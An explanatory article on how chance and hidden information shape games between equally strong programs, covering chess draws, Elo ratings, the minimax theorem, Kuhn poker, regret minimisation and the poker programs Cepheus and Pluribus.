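# Chance and hidden information in games between equally strong AIs

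## Chance, hidden information and equal strength: the basic ideas

Programs now outplay the best humans at chess, poker and many other games, so their only serious opponents are other programs. Two equally strong programs usually draw at chess, but at poker or backgammon one nearly always comes out ahead, and luck largely determines which. Dice, hidden cards, and choices that both sides make in secret explain this difference. Real conflicts have similar features, so the comparison is relevant to what might happen if equally capable AIs came into conflict.

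### What a game can contain

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, count auctions, negotiation and security as games in this sense. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, because every chip one player wins comes from the other.

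Bowling and colleagues describe a game as a tree. A player chooses the branch at each fork, except at chance moves, where a dice roll or a deal of cards decides it. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff.

Hidden information, technically called imperfect information, means facts about the state of the game that one player knows and another does not. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player holding the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Those are two different places in the game tree, but the player has to follow the same plan in both.

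A secret simultaneous choice, as in rock-paper-scissors, is a brief case of hidden information. The game would be the same if one player chose first and sealed the choice in an envelope, and the other then chose without looking. Until the envelope was opened, the first player would know something the second didn't.

Secrecy is also why good players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, opponents will soon learn to beat a player who always throws rock by throwing paper. Players can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

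Two yes-or-no questions, whether the game has chance moves and whether it has hidden information, sort most familiar games. Northern Arizona University teaches the scheme as a two-by-two table, and it handles the five games that matter most here:

| Game | Chance moves | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | None |
| Backgammon | Dice | None |
| Fog of War chess | None | Enemy pieces out of view |
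| Poker | The deal | The opponent's cards |
| Rock-paper-scissors | None | The opponent's choice, until both reveal |

Backgammon involves chance but no hidden information, though people tend to misclassify it. Neither player knows the next roll, and neither knows more about it than the other. Bowling and colleagues accordingly list backgammon with chess and checkers.

Fog of War chess is chess with most of the opponent's pieces hidden. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes the rules. After every move, each player sees only the squares their own pieces can legally move to. A player whose pawn is blocked knows that something is in front of it, but not what. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king, sometimes because its owner never saw the attacker. The game has no dice or dealt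 cards, but a strong player still has to randomise to some extent, because an opponent who has learned a fixed way of playing can exploit it.

The Northern Arizona table and teaching slides from the University of Houston both put "nuclear war" in the same cell as poker and bridge. The labels aren't analyses of war, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since each side has secrets and accidents happen.

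### Expected value and standard deviation

When a game involves chance, a single result is not enough to describe a contest, so we mainly use two numbers, the expected value and the standard deviation. The expected value is the average result over many repetitions. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single result from that average. It is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

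If two people toss a fair coin for a dollar, each has an expected gain of zero, with a standard deviation of one dollar. If they play rock, paper, scissors at random for the same stake, each wins, loses or ties a third of the time, so the expected gain is still zero but the standard deviation is about 82 cents.

Poker players measure winnings in big blinds (bb), the larger of the forced bets that start a hand. Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single hand of heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form with fixed bet sizes, at around 5 bb. They measure the quality of a strategy in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, so one hand gives almost no evidence of who plays better.

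### Zermelo's result

Games with neither chance moves nor hidden information are a special case, and the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo found out why in 1913. His paper on chess is generally agreed to contain the first formal theorem of game theory. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, concluded from the German text that most modern statements of the theorem are to some degree incorrect. In the version closest to what Zermelo did, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) extends this to every two-player game of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages.

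The easiest way to see this is to work backwards from the end, though Schwalbe and Walker point out that Zermelo himself argued differently. Every finished position is labelled a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and each earlier position gets its label from the positions one move later. If the player to move can reach a position that is a win for them, the current position is also a win for them. If every move leads to a win for the opponent, it is a loss. Otherwise it is a draw. Repeating this step eventually labels the opening position. Two perfect players will always reach that result, though they may get there by different routes because several moves can preserve the same label.

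Perfect play can end in a win or a draw, depending on the game. Connect Four is a win for whoever moves first, so if both players were perfect, the first player would win every game. Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. For chess, Zermelo's theorem does not determine the result. Some later writers took Zermelo to have shown that White, who moves first, cannot lose, but Schwalbe and Walker reject that reading because Zermelo's conditions allow for a forced win by Black.

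A backgammon position before a roll can't be labelled "win" or "loss", but it can have a number, the average over all possible rolls. Hidden information is a bigger problem, because players cannot tell which position they are in. As Bowling and colleagues note, a position in the middle of such a game no longer has a unique value. The game as a whole still has one. The mathematician John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 is the basis for equilibrium strategies, which secure at least that value, on average, against any opponent.

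### Why equal chess programs draw

No chess program plays perfectly, so Zermelo's theorem alone does not explain why programs draw. In 1928–29 the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár stated more clearly that every position, not only the opening one, is won for one side, won for the other, or drawn. If the opening position of chess is drawn, as experience strongly suggests, a player loses only by making a mistake large enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one. Slightly inferior moves mostly keep the position drawn, so a program can be a little worse off for fifty moves and still draw.

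The developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, scale its evaluations so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. An evaluation of 0.0 means nearly a 100% chance of a draw, and they expect this chance to get closer to 100% as programs improve. They estimated these probabilities from games that the December 2022 version played against itself, at a minute a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. White's advantage at the start of a game is small on this sort of scale. The organisers of TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, put it at 0.15 to 0.20 on traditional programs.

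Correspondence chess shows most clearly what happens when equally strong players meet in a game without chance or hidden information. Players take days over a move and may consult chess programs, so everyone has access to about the same strength. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In one game of that final, Edwards pressed for a win in a locked position for dozens of moves and believed the next step of the plan would work. But that step needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules of chess make a draw. The game was drawn on move 119.

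The next final showed an even stronger tendency towards draws. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins came because one player, the former champion A.S. Dronov, died during the event. The ten opponents who won this way shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 23, 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

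Contests between chess programs can produce many decisive games, but only because the organisers choose openings that favour one side. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the TCEC final of early 2026, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws. The organisers start these games from openings in which one side already stands clearly better, and each program plays each opening from both sides. Without that bias, they say, very strong and closely matched programs would draw close to 90% of their games at long time limits. The 2019 final had 81 draws in 100 games. Programs have become much stronger since then, so the fall to 36 probably comes from more unbalanced openings rather than worse play.

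### A drawn game and breaking even

A draw is the result of a single game, while breaking even means having an average result of zero. People confuse the two because they usually coincide in chess between equal programs, where the expected value is zero and nearly every game is drawn. The coin-tossers also have an expected value of zero, but they never draw, because one of them wins a dollar on every toss.

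As with the coin, two poker strategies can be equal even though one player will very likely win the next hand. Bowling and colleagues note that in games with hidden information the game value is usually a number on a continuous scale, not a "win", "loss" or "draw", and that players achieve it only "in expectation", over many plays. Equal strength therefore fixes the average result, but the spread around it depends on the game. Two equal chess programs that draw nine games in ten and split the rest evenly have a standard deviation of about 0.32 points a game (again counting a win as +1), compared with 1 for the coin.

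Decisive results can also occur without luck. If two identical programs play an opening so lopsided that the favoured side always wins, once from each side, they finish 1–1 with two decisive games and no luck involved. But luck can affect chess even though the game has no dice. TCEC's organisers admit that their unpredictable choice of openings adds an element of chance. They also worry that in a 100-game final with 95 draws, a champion who won three games and lost two may have reached the final on skill and won it entirely on luck.

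### Three meanings of "equally strong"

The simplest case of equal strength is a program playing a copy of itself. By symmetry, neither copy can have an edge if they swap seats. They need to swap because one seat may be better than the other. For example, Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has the advantage in heads-up limit hold'em. Being evenly matched with a copy of itself doesn't show that a program plays well. Two copies of a program that always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors will tie every time, but both would lose every throw to an opponent who noticed the pattern.

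More often, "equally strong" means equal ratings. The Elo system, which chess uses, predicts the average score between two players from the gap between their ratings, so equal ratings predict a score of 50%. Players can score 50% by drawing every game or by splitting wins and losses evenly. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is a convincing victory but corresponds to a rating gap of only about 60 points.

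Elo also assumes that skill lies on a single scale from worse to better. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) states that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results if and only if the log-odds of winning sum to zero around any loop of players, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A must beat C about 76% of the time for Elo ratings to reproduce all three results.

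Real results between two players do not always match their Elo ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with three agents in which C beats both A and B more often than not, A beats only B, and Elo still gives A and C the same rating. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses three rock-paper-scissors players who start out random and then drift, one towards rock, one towards paper and one towards scissors. By the end of the drift, the three have identical ratings by symmetry, yet the rock player always beats the scissors player. Equal ratings therefore mean equal results against some pool of opponents, which may be a poor guide to a particular pairing.

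In the strictest sense, two sides are equally strong when both play equilibrium strategies. Their strategies may differ, since a game can have several equilibria, but in a zero-sum game each player's expected value is the same in all of them. Neither side can then improve its average result by changing its play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each option a third of the time. If both players do this, they will tie a third of their throws on average, and luck alone will decide the rest.

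## What an unexploitable strategy guarantees

Rock-paper-scissors has a simple equilibrium strategy. Poker is much more complicated, and in the early 1920s mathematicians did not know whether it had an equilibrium strategy. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that one exists for every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has a finite number of options, including two-player poker.

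### The minimax theorem

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) retraces how von Neumann first simplified what a game is. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation the player could meet, so each player can pick one before the game begins, without knowing the other's choice. Only chance can then affect the result, and von Neumann removed chance from the mathematics by replacing each result with its expected value. Any two-player zero-sum game then becomes a table, with a row for each of one player's plans, a column for each of the other's, and the first player's average winnings in each cell. The table for poker is astronomically large, but the reasoning is the same as for a small one.

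This step averages out luck. One cell might hold a zero because the players always draw, and another because they toss a coin for a million dollars, but the theorem applies to both in the same way.

Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, gives a small example, a penalty kick in football. The kicker aims right, middle or left, and the keeper has to commit before seeing where the ball goes. Forgó made up plausible numbers for the goals a kicker would score in ten attempts:

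| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kicker shoots down the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kicker shoots left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always makes the same choice can guarantee only five goals, by shooting left or right, because a keeper who notices will go the same way. A keeper who always makes the same choice does best to stay in the middle, which concedes at most eight. Because these numbers differ, no pair of fixed choices is stable, and one side could always do better by switching.

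With mixed strategies, the kicker can guarantee the same average that the keeper can hold them to. If the kicker chooses at random, shooting right five times in twelve, left five times in twelve and down the middle twice in twelve, they average about 7.2 goals in ten whatever the keeper does. By using the same probabilities, the keeper can hold any kicker to that average.

The minimax theorem states that mixed strategies always close the gap. Write *p* for the first player's mixed strategy, *q* for the second player's, and *E*(*p*, *q*) for the first player's expected value, which is the average of all the cells in the table, each weighted by its probability. Then:

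max over *p* of (min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*)) = min over *q* of (max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*))

On the left-hand side, the first player chooses *p* knowing that the second player will see it and pick the most damaging reply. On the right-hand side, the second player chooses first. Choosing second can't hurt, so the left side is never larger than the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, so neither player loses anything on average by revealing their probabilities first. The number on both sides is the game value. The French mathematician Émile Borel had tried to prove this equality before von Neumann proved it, and according to Forgó came to doubt it.

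Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is the game value minus the strategy's average result against the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a throw, the game value is zero. A player who always throws rock loses a dollar every time to an opponent who always throws paper, so the exploitability is a dollar per throw. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses to that same opponent half the time and wins a quarter of the time, so the exploitability is 25 cents per throw. Only throwing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

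### Why the randomness has to be secret

An opponent gains nothing from knowing that a player throws rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time. Whatever the opponent throws, the player wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third. Publishing the source code of a program that plays this way would not help its opponents, provided that the code does not reveal the next throw.

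Kjeldsen describes von Neumann's picture of the process, in which the player fills an urn with numbered slips in the chosen proportions, draws one, and plays the strategy with that number. The opponent may know what is in the urn but must not see the slip. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees every slip wins every throw. If the opponent learns one throw in ten in advance, the player loses those throws and breaks even on the rest, for an average loss of 10 cents per throw at a dollar stake. Exploitability does not measure this risk, because its calculation assumes that the draws stay secret. A computer program would face the same risk if its opponent could predict the output of its random number generator.

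Facebook AI (2019), the research lab that helped build the six-player poker program Pluribus, points out that a good move in chess is good however often a player makes it. The value of a bluff, however, depends on how often the player bluffs. Opponents always fold to a player who never bluffs, and a player who always bluffs loses a lot of money to opponents who call. Players also need secret randomness in games other than poker, such as Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields.

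Darren Elias, a poker professional who played against Pluribus, considered mixed strategies the program's major strength. He thought that humans try to use them too, but that most cannot randomise perfectly and consistently.

### Kuhn's three-card poker

Harold Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced poker to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can check (pass the turn without betting) or bet one more chip.

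If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first must call or fold. When nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if there was a bet and a call, and one chip otherwise.

Common sense rules out most of the possible strategies. Nobody should fold the king or call a bet with the jack. Betting the queen gains nothing, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. The first player still has to decide how often to bluff with the jack, bet the king, and call with the queen. The second player has to decide how often to bluff with the jack after a check and how often to call a bet with the queen.

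In the simplest equilibrium, the first player always checks. The second player then always bets the king, always checks the queen, and bluffs with the jack one time in three. If the second player bets, the first player folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen one time in three. The second player must also be ready to respond to a bet in the same way, even though the first player never bets in this equilibrium.

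The second player has to bluff with the jack one third of the time to make calling and folding equally good for a first player who holds the queen and faces a bet. The second player holds either the king, and always bets it, or the jack, and bets it with some probability *b*. The two cards are equally likely, so the first player faces *b* bluffs for every bet with the king. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*). Folding always loses one chip. Calling and folding are equally good when 2*b* − 2 = −(1 + *b*), which gives *b* = 1/3. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player would gain by always folding the queen. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player would gain by always calling with it.

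A similar calculation determines how often the first player calls with the queen. If the first player checks, a second player with the jack loses one chip by checking too. A bluff loses two chips if the first player has the king. If the first player has the queen and calls with probability *c*, the bluff loses two chips with probability *c* and otherwise wins one, which averages 1 − 3*c*. The queen and the king are equally likely, so the bluff is worth (−2 + 1 − 3*c*)/2, which equals the −1 from checking when *c* = 1/3.

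The second player's calls with the queen deter the first player from betting. The first player could profit by bluffing with the jack if the second player called less than a third of the time, and by betting the king if the second player called more often.

Under these strategies, three of the six equally likely deals always end the same way. A first player with the jack loses one chip, either at the showdown against the queen or by folding to a bet from the king. A first player with the king wins one chip from the queen, since both players check.

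The random choices affect the other three deals. When the first player has the queen and the second has the jack, the second player checks two times in three, losing one chip, and otherwise bluffs. The first player calls a third of these bluffs, winning two chips, and folds the better hand to the rest. When the first player has the queen and the second has the king, the first player calls the second player's bet a third of the time, losing two chips, and otherwise folds, losing one. When the first player has the king and the second has the jack, the first player wins two chips if the second player bluffs and one if not.

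The table gives the chance of each result for the first player:

| First player's card | Second player's card | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Jack | King | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 1/9 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 0 | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
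| All six deals together | | 4/54 | 21/54 | 26/54 | 3/54 | −1/18 |

The first player's average result is (4 × 2 + 21 × 1 − 26 × 1 − 3 × 2)/54 = −3/54, or −1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the game value Kuhn found. The average of the squared results is (4 × 4 + 21 + 26 + 3 × 4)/54, or about 1.389. Subtracting the square of the average, about 0.003, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.18 chips per hand, roughly 21 times the second player's edge.

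Two perfect players never tie a hand, since every result is a gain or a loss of one or two chips. The first player wins 25 hands in 54 and the second wins 29. The higher card wins 52 hands in 54, so the deal determines nearly every result. The lower card wins only when the first player folds the queen to a bluff.

Hidden information doesn't always force players to randomise, even in this game. Kuhn also solved it for other bet sizes. If the bet is at least twice the size of the chip each player puts in at the start, bluffing is no longer profitable. The first player can always check, then call a bet only with the king, the second player can bet only with the king, and the game value is zero. The player with the higher card then wins the same amount every time. This version resembles chess between equal programs in that both sides follow fixed plans and break even on average, but no hand can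 end in a draw.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to average results, so a player can still lose a particular game. Bowling and colleagues note that even a player using the best counter-strategy to an exploitable poker strategy is not certain to be ahead after any finite number of hands. In Kuhn poker, the second player has the better seat, but after 100 hands of equilibrium play the first player still has about a 30% chance of being ahead. The second player needs around 1,200 hands, without switching seats, to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

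An equilibrium strategy also doesn't win as much as possible from weak players. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker never bluffs but otherwise plays correctly. A first player who noticed could fold every queen to a bet, bet every king, and win 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, so the mistake has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip. But a first player who sticks to the always-check equilibrium still loses 1/18 per hand, the same as against a perfect opponent, because calling with a queen one third of the time makes the second player's bluffing rate irrelevant.

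Some mistakes do lose to an equilibrium strategy. If the second player always bets the queen after a check, the first player's equilibrium strategy wins an extra chip whenever it has the king against the queen. Its average rises from −1/18 to +1/9, even though it plays the same way as before. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls this an expected-value mistake, meaning an action that a perfect player would never take and that loses money to one. Taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely is a frequency mistake, which loses nothing to an equilibrium player. In rock-paper-scissors, every mistake is a frequency mistake, so the equilibrium strategy there never wins on average.

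GTO Wizard, a company that teaches poker strategy, ran the benchmark in March 2026, testing language models against its own near-equilibrium program. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 bb per 100 hands. It also mixed too little, reraising an opening raise only with its very best hands, which made its cards easy to guess. The company's program does not adapt to its opponents, so the score reflects the models' expected-value mistakes but not their predictability. An opponent that did adapt could presumably win more.

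A nearly unexploitable strategy can win far less against a weak opponent than the best counter-strategy would. Bowling and colleagues tested a 2009 program called Hyperborean at heads-up limit hold'em. The best counter-strategy would have won 441 mbb per hand against it, but their near-equilibrium program, Cepheus, won only about 19. A poor strategy can lose very slowly to a nearly perfect one, so a close match does not show that both sides play well.

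A player has to find a weakness before exploiting it, and that takes time. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005), programs learned to beat opponents at Kuhn poker from the first player's seat. One typical opponent called with the queen 17% of the time and bluffed with the jack 20% of the time, both below the correct rate of one third. The best reply to this opponent wins about 0.05 chips per hand, while any equilibrium strategy loses 0.056. Even though the opponent never changed its play, the better of the two learning methods needed about 200 hands to come close to the best reply. Most of the other opponents took several hundred. Smaller gains came sooner, and switching from learning to exploiting after 50 hands worked well in matches of 50 to 400 hands.

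A player who exploits an opponent also gives up the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm (2019), the developers of Pluribus, give the example of a player who always throws paper against someone who always throws rock. The opponent could switch to scissors at any moment and then win every time. Kjeldsen reports that some critics have called von Neumann's solution too defensive, since it is the best a player can do in the worst case. This criticism has less force against an equally strong program, because there may be no weakness to find and the opponent will be looking for one too.

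Strategies with the same average result can still have different swings. Kuhn found that the first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. They can bet the king as often as they like, provided that they bluff with the jack a third as often and call with the queen more often as they bet the king more. At one extreme, the first player always bets the king, bluffs with the jack a third of the time and calls with the queen two thirds of the time.

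Over the same six deals, the first player now wins two chips in 5 hands out of 54, wins one in 23, loses one in 16 and loses two in 10. The average is still −1/18, but the standard deviation rises from 1.18 to about 1.35. The first player wins more than half the hands (28 of 54) but still loses chips overall because the average loss is larger than the average win. A player who dislikes risk has a reason to prefer the always-check strategy, although both strategies are optimal in the minimax sense.

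Finally, an unexploitable strategy guarantees a player only the game value, which can be a loss. Kuhn suggests that the first player is at a disadvantage because they have to take the initiative. In heads-up limit hold'em, the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand, according to Bowling and colleagues. Brown and Sandholm therefore claim that an equilibrium player will not lose on average, but only for games in which neither side has a built-in advantage or the players alternate sides. Players cannot alternate sides in a contest that happens only once.

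### Three or more players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer provides such a guarantee. Brown and Sandholm explain why with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to do this.

Suppose the ring is a clock face with three players. One equilibrium puts them at 12, 4 and 8, another at 1, 5 and 9, and a third at 2, 6 and 10. If each player works out a different one and takes a position from it, they can end up at 12, 5 and 6. Although all three calculated correctly, the players at 5 and 6 do badly because they are only an hour apart, while the player at 12 is five hours from the nearest rival.

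In a two-player zero-sum game, any pair of equilibrium strategies produces exactly the game value. In Kuhn poker, the first player can pick any of its equilibrium strategies without telling the second, and its average payoff is always −1/18 if the second player also plays an equilibrium strategy.

Kuhn poker loses this property when a third player joins. In a three-player version with a fourth card in the deck, the second player loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand in every equilibrium of a known family. The second player can shift winnings between the first and third players, in either direction, while staying in equilibrium and without changing its own average result. The first player's average result therefore depends on the second player's choice, even though the first player's strategy stays the same.

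Two players can run into the same difficulty if the game isn't zero-sum. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If each driver follows a different equilibrium, they crash. Facebook AI notes that two-player zero-sum interactions are common in recreational games but very rare in real life. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats strong human players in practice, rather than for an equilibrium.

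## How poker programs approach equilibrium: Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus

Kuhn poker has only 12 decision points, counting each card a player can hold in each betting situation, so a person can solve it with algebra. Two-player limit hold'em has about 319 trillion. Programs for games of this size find near-equilibrium strategies by playing against themselves, and most use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive Texas hold'em program in at least the six years up to 2019 used some form of CFR.

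### Learning from regret

In this method, regret is how much more a player would have won with a different action if everything else had stayed the same. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, start with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. A player throws rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have tied, a dollar better, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, two dollars better, so its regret is 2. Rock has a regret of 0 because the player threw it.

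The player then chooses the next throw at random, in proportion to the regrets. That means never throwing rock, throwing paper a third of the time and throwing scissors two thirds of the time. Suppose the player happens to throw scissors and the opponent throws rock. Rock would have been a dollar better and paper two dollars better, and the player adds these regrets to the earlier ones:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
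|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets from the first throw | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities for the second throw | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regrets from the second throw | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regrets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for the third throw | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A total can also be negative if an action would usually have done worse than the one the player took. The player ignores actions with negative totals, but chooses each action with equal probability if none has a positive total.

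This would be a bad way to play against a real opponent who knew the method. The opponent could do the same sums, see that the player now favours paper, and throw scissors, and the player would adjust only after losing. So the program plays both sides itself, in private, where no one else can exploit its intermediate strategies. Those strategies swing erratically, but in a two-player zero-sum game the two players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

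Suppose the first player has won *V* per round on average, and neither player could have done better by more than a small amount *ε* per round with any single fixed strategy. Then the second player's average strategy holds every opponent to at most *V* + *ε*, because a fixed strategy that won more against it would have improved the first player's result by more than *ε* per round. By the same argument, the first player's average strategy wins at least *V* − *ε* against anyone. The game value lies between these two numbers, so neither average strategy has an exploitability above 2*ε*. Choosing actions in proportion to regret guarantees that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so *ε* shrinks towards zero.

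A strategy in poker is a complete plan, and there are far too many plans to keep a regret for each. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 decision points but more than 10^86 plans, even counting only those without randomising. CFR instead keeps a separate regret for each action at each decision point. If all of these are small, the regret for every complete plan is small too.

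In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose both players start by choosing every action with equal probability, and the first player holds the queen, checks and faces a bet. The second player bets the jack and the king equally often, so calling is equally likely to win or lose two chips and averages zero. Folding loses one chip. The first player calls half the time and so averages −1/2, which gives calling a regret of +1/2 and folding a regret of −1/2.

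CFR multiplies these regrets by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this decision. Here the chance is 1/6, because the first player gets the queen one time in three and the second player bets half the time. The regrets become +1/12 and −1/12. They are called counterfactual because the calculation leaves out how often the first player checks, as if that player had set out to reach this decision.

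Calling is the only action with positive regret, so in the next round the first player will always call here. That would be a mistake against a good opponent, who would stop bluffing, but later rounds correct it. In the long run, the average frequency of calling is between one third and two thirds, the range that Kuhn's equilibrium strategies allow.

The whole method therefore repeats a few steps, millions or billions of times in some versions:

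1. Play a hand, or go through every possible hand, with each side's current strategy.
2. At each decision point, work out what every available action would have won on average, and compare it with what the current strategy wins.
3. Add the difference to that action's total regret.
4. Set the next strategy by choosing actions in proportion to their positive regrets.
5. Include the strategy just used in a running average, which is the final answer.

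The second step is possible because the program controls both sides, so it can compute exactly how the opponent would have responded. Real players never learn what would have happened if they had called.

### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

In 2015 the University of Alberta's program Cepheus became the first to essentially solve a poker game that people play competitively, heads-up limit hold'em. The game has about 14 trillion decision points when those that differ only in the suits of the cards are counted as one, a thousand times as many as any hidden-information game solved before.

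Bowling and colleagues compressed the strategy and the regrets, which would ordinarily have taken 262 terabytes to store, to under 11. To save time they used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets every negative regret total to zero. In ordinary CFR, the program doesn't try an action with a total regret of −100 again until the action has regained all 100. In CFR+ the program can return to the action as soon as it proves useful. The strategies in CFR+ also came close to equilibrium without averaging, so the team used the latest ones. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors and went through the whole game 1,579 times.

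The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand, so it isn't an exact equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a player who always makes the best possible reply to the strategy could not show, with 95% confidence, that it was imperfect in a lifetime of play. They take a lifetime to be 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands against Cepheus.

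The calculation depends on how much luck affects the results. One hand has a standard deviation of about 5 bb, so the total over a lifetime of 61 million hands has a standard deviation of about 39,000 bb. The perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 bb from Cepheus in that time, which is only about one and a half standard deviations, so Cepheus would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing ahead. If two copies of Cepheus played each other for as long, swapping seats, neither would have an edge, but one would probably finish tens of thousands of big blinds ahead.

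The same computation puts the dealer's edge between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 on average against any opponent, and in the other seat it loses at most 89.7 on average to any dealer. The edge is about 90 times the most an opponent can win per hand from Cepheus, averaged over both seats, but less than 2% of the standard deviation of a single hand.

As dealer, Cepheus almost never just calls on its first action (0.06% of the time), which agrees with conventional wisdom. Other parts of its strategy surprised good players. Also as dealer, it almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first betting round, even with a pair of aces, whereas some strong players do this with many hands. In the other seat, it plays more hands than most people would. Other equilibrium strategies may play differently, so these differences don't show that the humans were wrong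 in every case.

The team also put Cepheus online for anyone to play. To separate skill from luck, they ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands on half of their hands, then measured their results on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand, and the bottom fifth lost 225. For comparison, a professional typically aims to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker opponent.

### Close matches between programs with very different flaws

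Before Cepheus, researchers mostly judged poker programs by playing them against each other. From 2006 the Annual Computer Poker Competition did this every year or so, and each competition's best programs beat the previous ones. The designers assumed their programs were getting closer to equilibrium, but nobody could check, because finding the best reply to a limit hold'em strategy seemed to require visiting 9 × 10^17 game states, which would take ten years at three billion a second.

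Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found several shortcuts. The most important uses the fact that an opponent cannot see a player's cards, so the opponent's chance of reaching a given point with each hand is the same whichever of up to 1,326 hands the player holds. The computer therefore needs to look it up only once. They measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies. According to Bowling and colleagues, the top programs beat each other by tiny margins but varied widely in exploitability.

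With Cepheus as an opponent, Bowling and colleagues could put the two measures side by side. The figures below are in mbb per hand, and they played each hand twice with the seats reversed to cut down on luck:

| Program | Loss to the best possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
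| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

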